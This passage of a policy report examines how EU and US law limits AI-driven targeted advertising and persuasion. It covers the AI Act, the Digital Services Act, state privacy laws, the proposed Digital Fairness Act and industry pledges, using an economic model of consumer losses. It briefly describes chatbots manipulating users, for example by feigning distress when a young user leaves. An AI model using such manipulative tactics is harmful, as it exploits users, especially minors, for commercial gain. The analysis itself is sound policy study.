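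| Youth AI Privacy Act | Introduced in 2026 | Yes, for minors | Bars ads to minors in chatbots | Yes |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a limit on persuasion. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. But Kopp (2026) points out in *The Persuasion Pipeline* that the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system materially distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm, and that the Act preserves lawful commercial practices such as advertising. Kopp works for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group.

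The threshold of significant harm is poorly suited to the losses in Dai and Koh's model. Overpaying a little for headphones rarely does one person significant harm, although many such purchases can add up to a large transfer. Also, 18 percent of what consumers lose to the seller's targeted campaign falls on people who see no ads but still pay the higher price, so a law that protects people from manipulation gives them no grounds for complaint.

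The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors, and from using sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, to profile anyone for advertising. A separate article prohibits platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. None of these rules stops a platform from estimating an adult's interest in a product from ordinary browsing, the kind of targeting that raises the price in the model.

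American privacy laws mainly limit how companies collect and use data. Maryland's law, which Kopp considers the strongest state law in force, restricts collection even where people consent, bans the sale of sensitive data and prohibits targeted ads to minors. California counts a company's inferences about a person as personal information, but its rules on automated decisions, in effect since January 2026, let people opt out only of "significant decisions", which expressly exclude advertising. The American Privacy Rights Act would have favoured the largest platforms by treating data that a platform gathers from its own users more leniently than data from elsewhere.

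In the running example, a limit on data helps consumers only if it leaves the seller with very coarse information. Consumers would still end up with −0.147 if the seller could sort them into only ten groups by valuation, but with 0.051 if it could sort them into only two. Consent rules also have mixed effects, because they can deprive wary consumers of useful information.

Kopp makes a related criticism of privacy law. Most of it governs the records a company keeps about identifiable people, but an AI system can classify a user during a conversation, act on that classification and then discard it. The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from 2026, would ban the use of young people's personal data for targeted ads but exempt marketing that responds to the user's latest prompt. The price a seller can charge depends on whether it can tell people apart when it advertises, not on whether it keeps a file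 afterwards.

Many of the American rules cover only children and teenagers. Washington's law bans tactics such as a chatbot pretending to be upset when a young user leaves, but these tactics prolong conversations and do not necessarily sell anything. If a seller charges everyone the same price, minors who are protected from ads still face the price that results from advertising to adults.

Regulators who cannot write a separate rule for every market could begin with those where manipulation is most profitable. Leung finds that limiting selective testimonials and framing, or requiring sellers to disclose bad outcomes, is most valuable for expensive products whose quality people learn only through use.

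### Reactions from advocates and industry

The European Commission announced the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). At the time of that post, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on the act.

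Consumer groups have mostly welcomed the proposal. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) supports it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new bans in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but argues that the Act leaves too much work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer harm a year, including lost time. That estimate covers everything from subscriptions to addictive design, so we can infer little from it about targeted advertising. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances but want clearer drafting, and leave open whether the proposal protects people well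 enough from personalized prices and AI agents.

Kopp wants lawmakers to regulate what AI systems can do to minors as well as the data that companies hold. The proposals would ban systems from estimating which young people are easiest to persuade and from inferring their emotions for commercial purposes. They would also ban the feedback loops through which systems learn which tactics work. In Dai and Koh's terms, these bans would limit both the ability to tell people apart and the ability to persuade them. The seller in the earlier example would lose the knowledge of consumers' susceptibility that let it raise its price from 0.82 to 0.88.

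Kopp would also like to end all advertising directed at children, but accepts that this proposal is the most open to challenge in American courts. Kopp cites a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court rejected restrictions on tobacco ads near schools because they would also have kept truthful information from adults. The same objection would apply much more strongly to a general ban on advertising, which gives consumers 0.125 in the example.

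Companies have preferred voluntary commitments. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would not show ads to users it predicts are under 18. Kopp objects that the promise covers only a testing phase, relies on an age-prediction model that OpenAI admits is imperfect, and has had no outside audit. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, asks advertisers to disclose the use of AI when it "materially" affects authenticity. Kopp notes that the industry sets this threshold itself. Neither measure limits how precisely a seller may target adults or how far it may persuade them.
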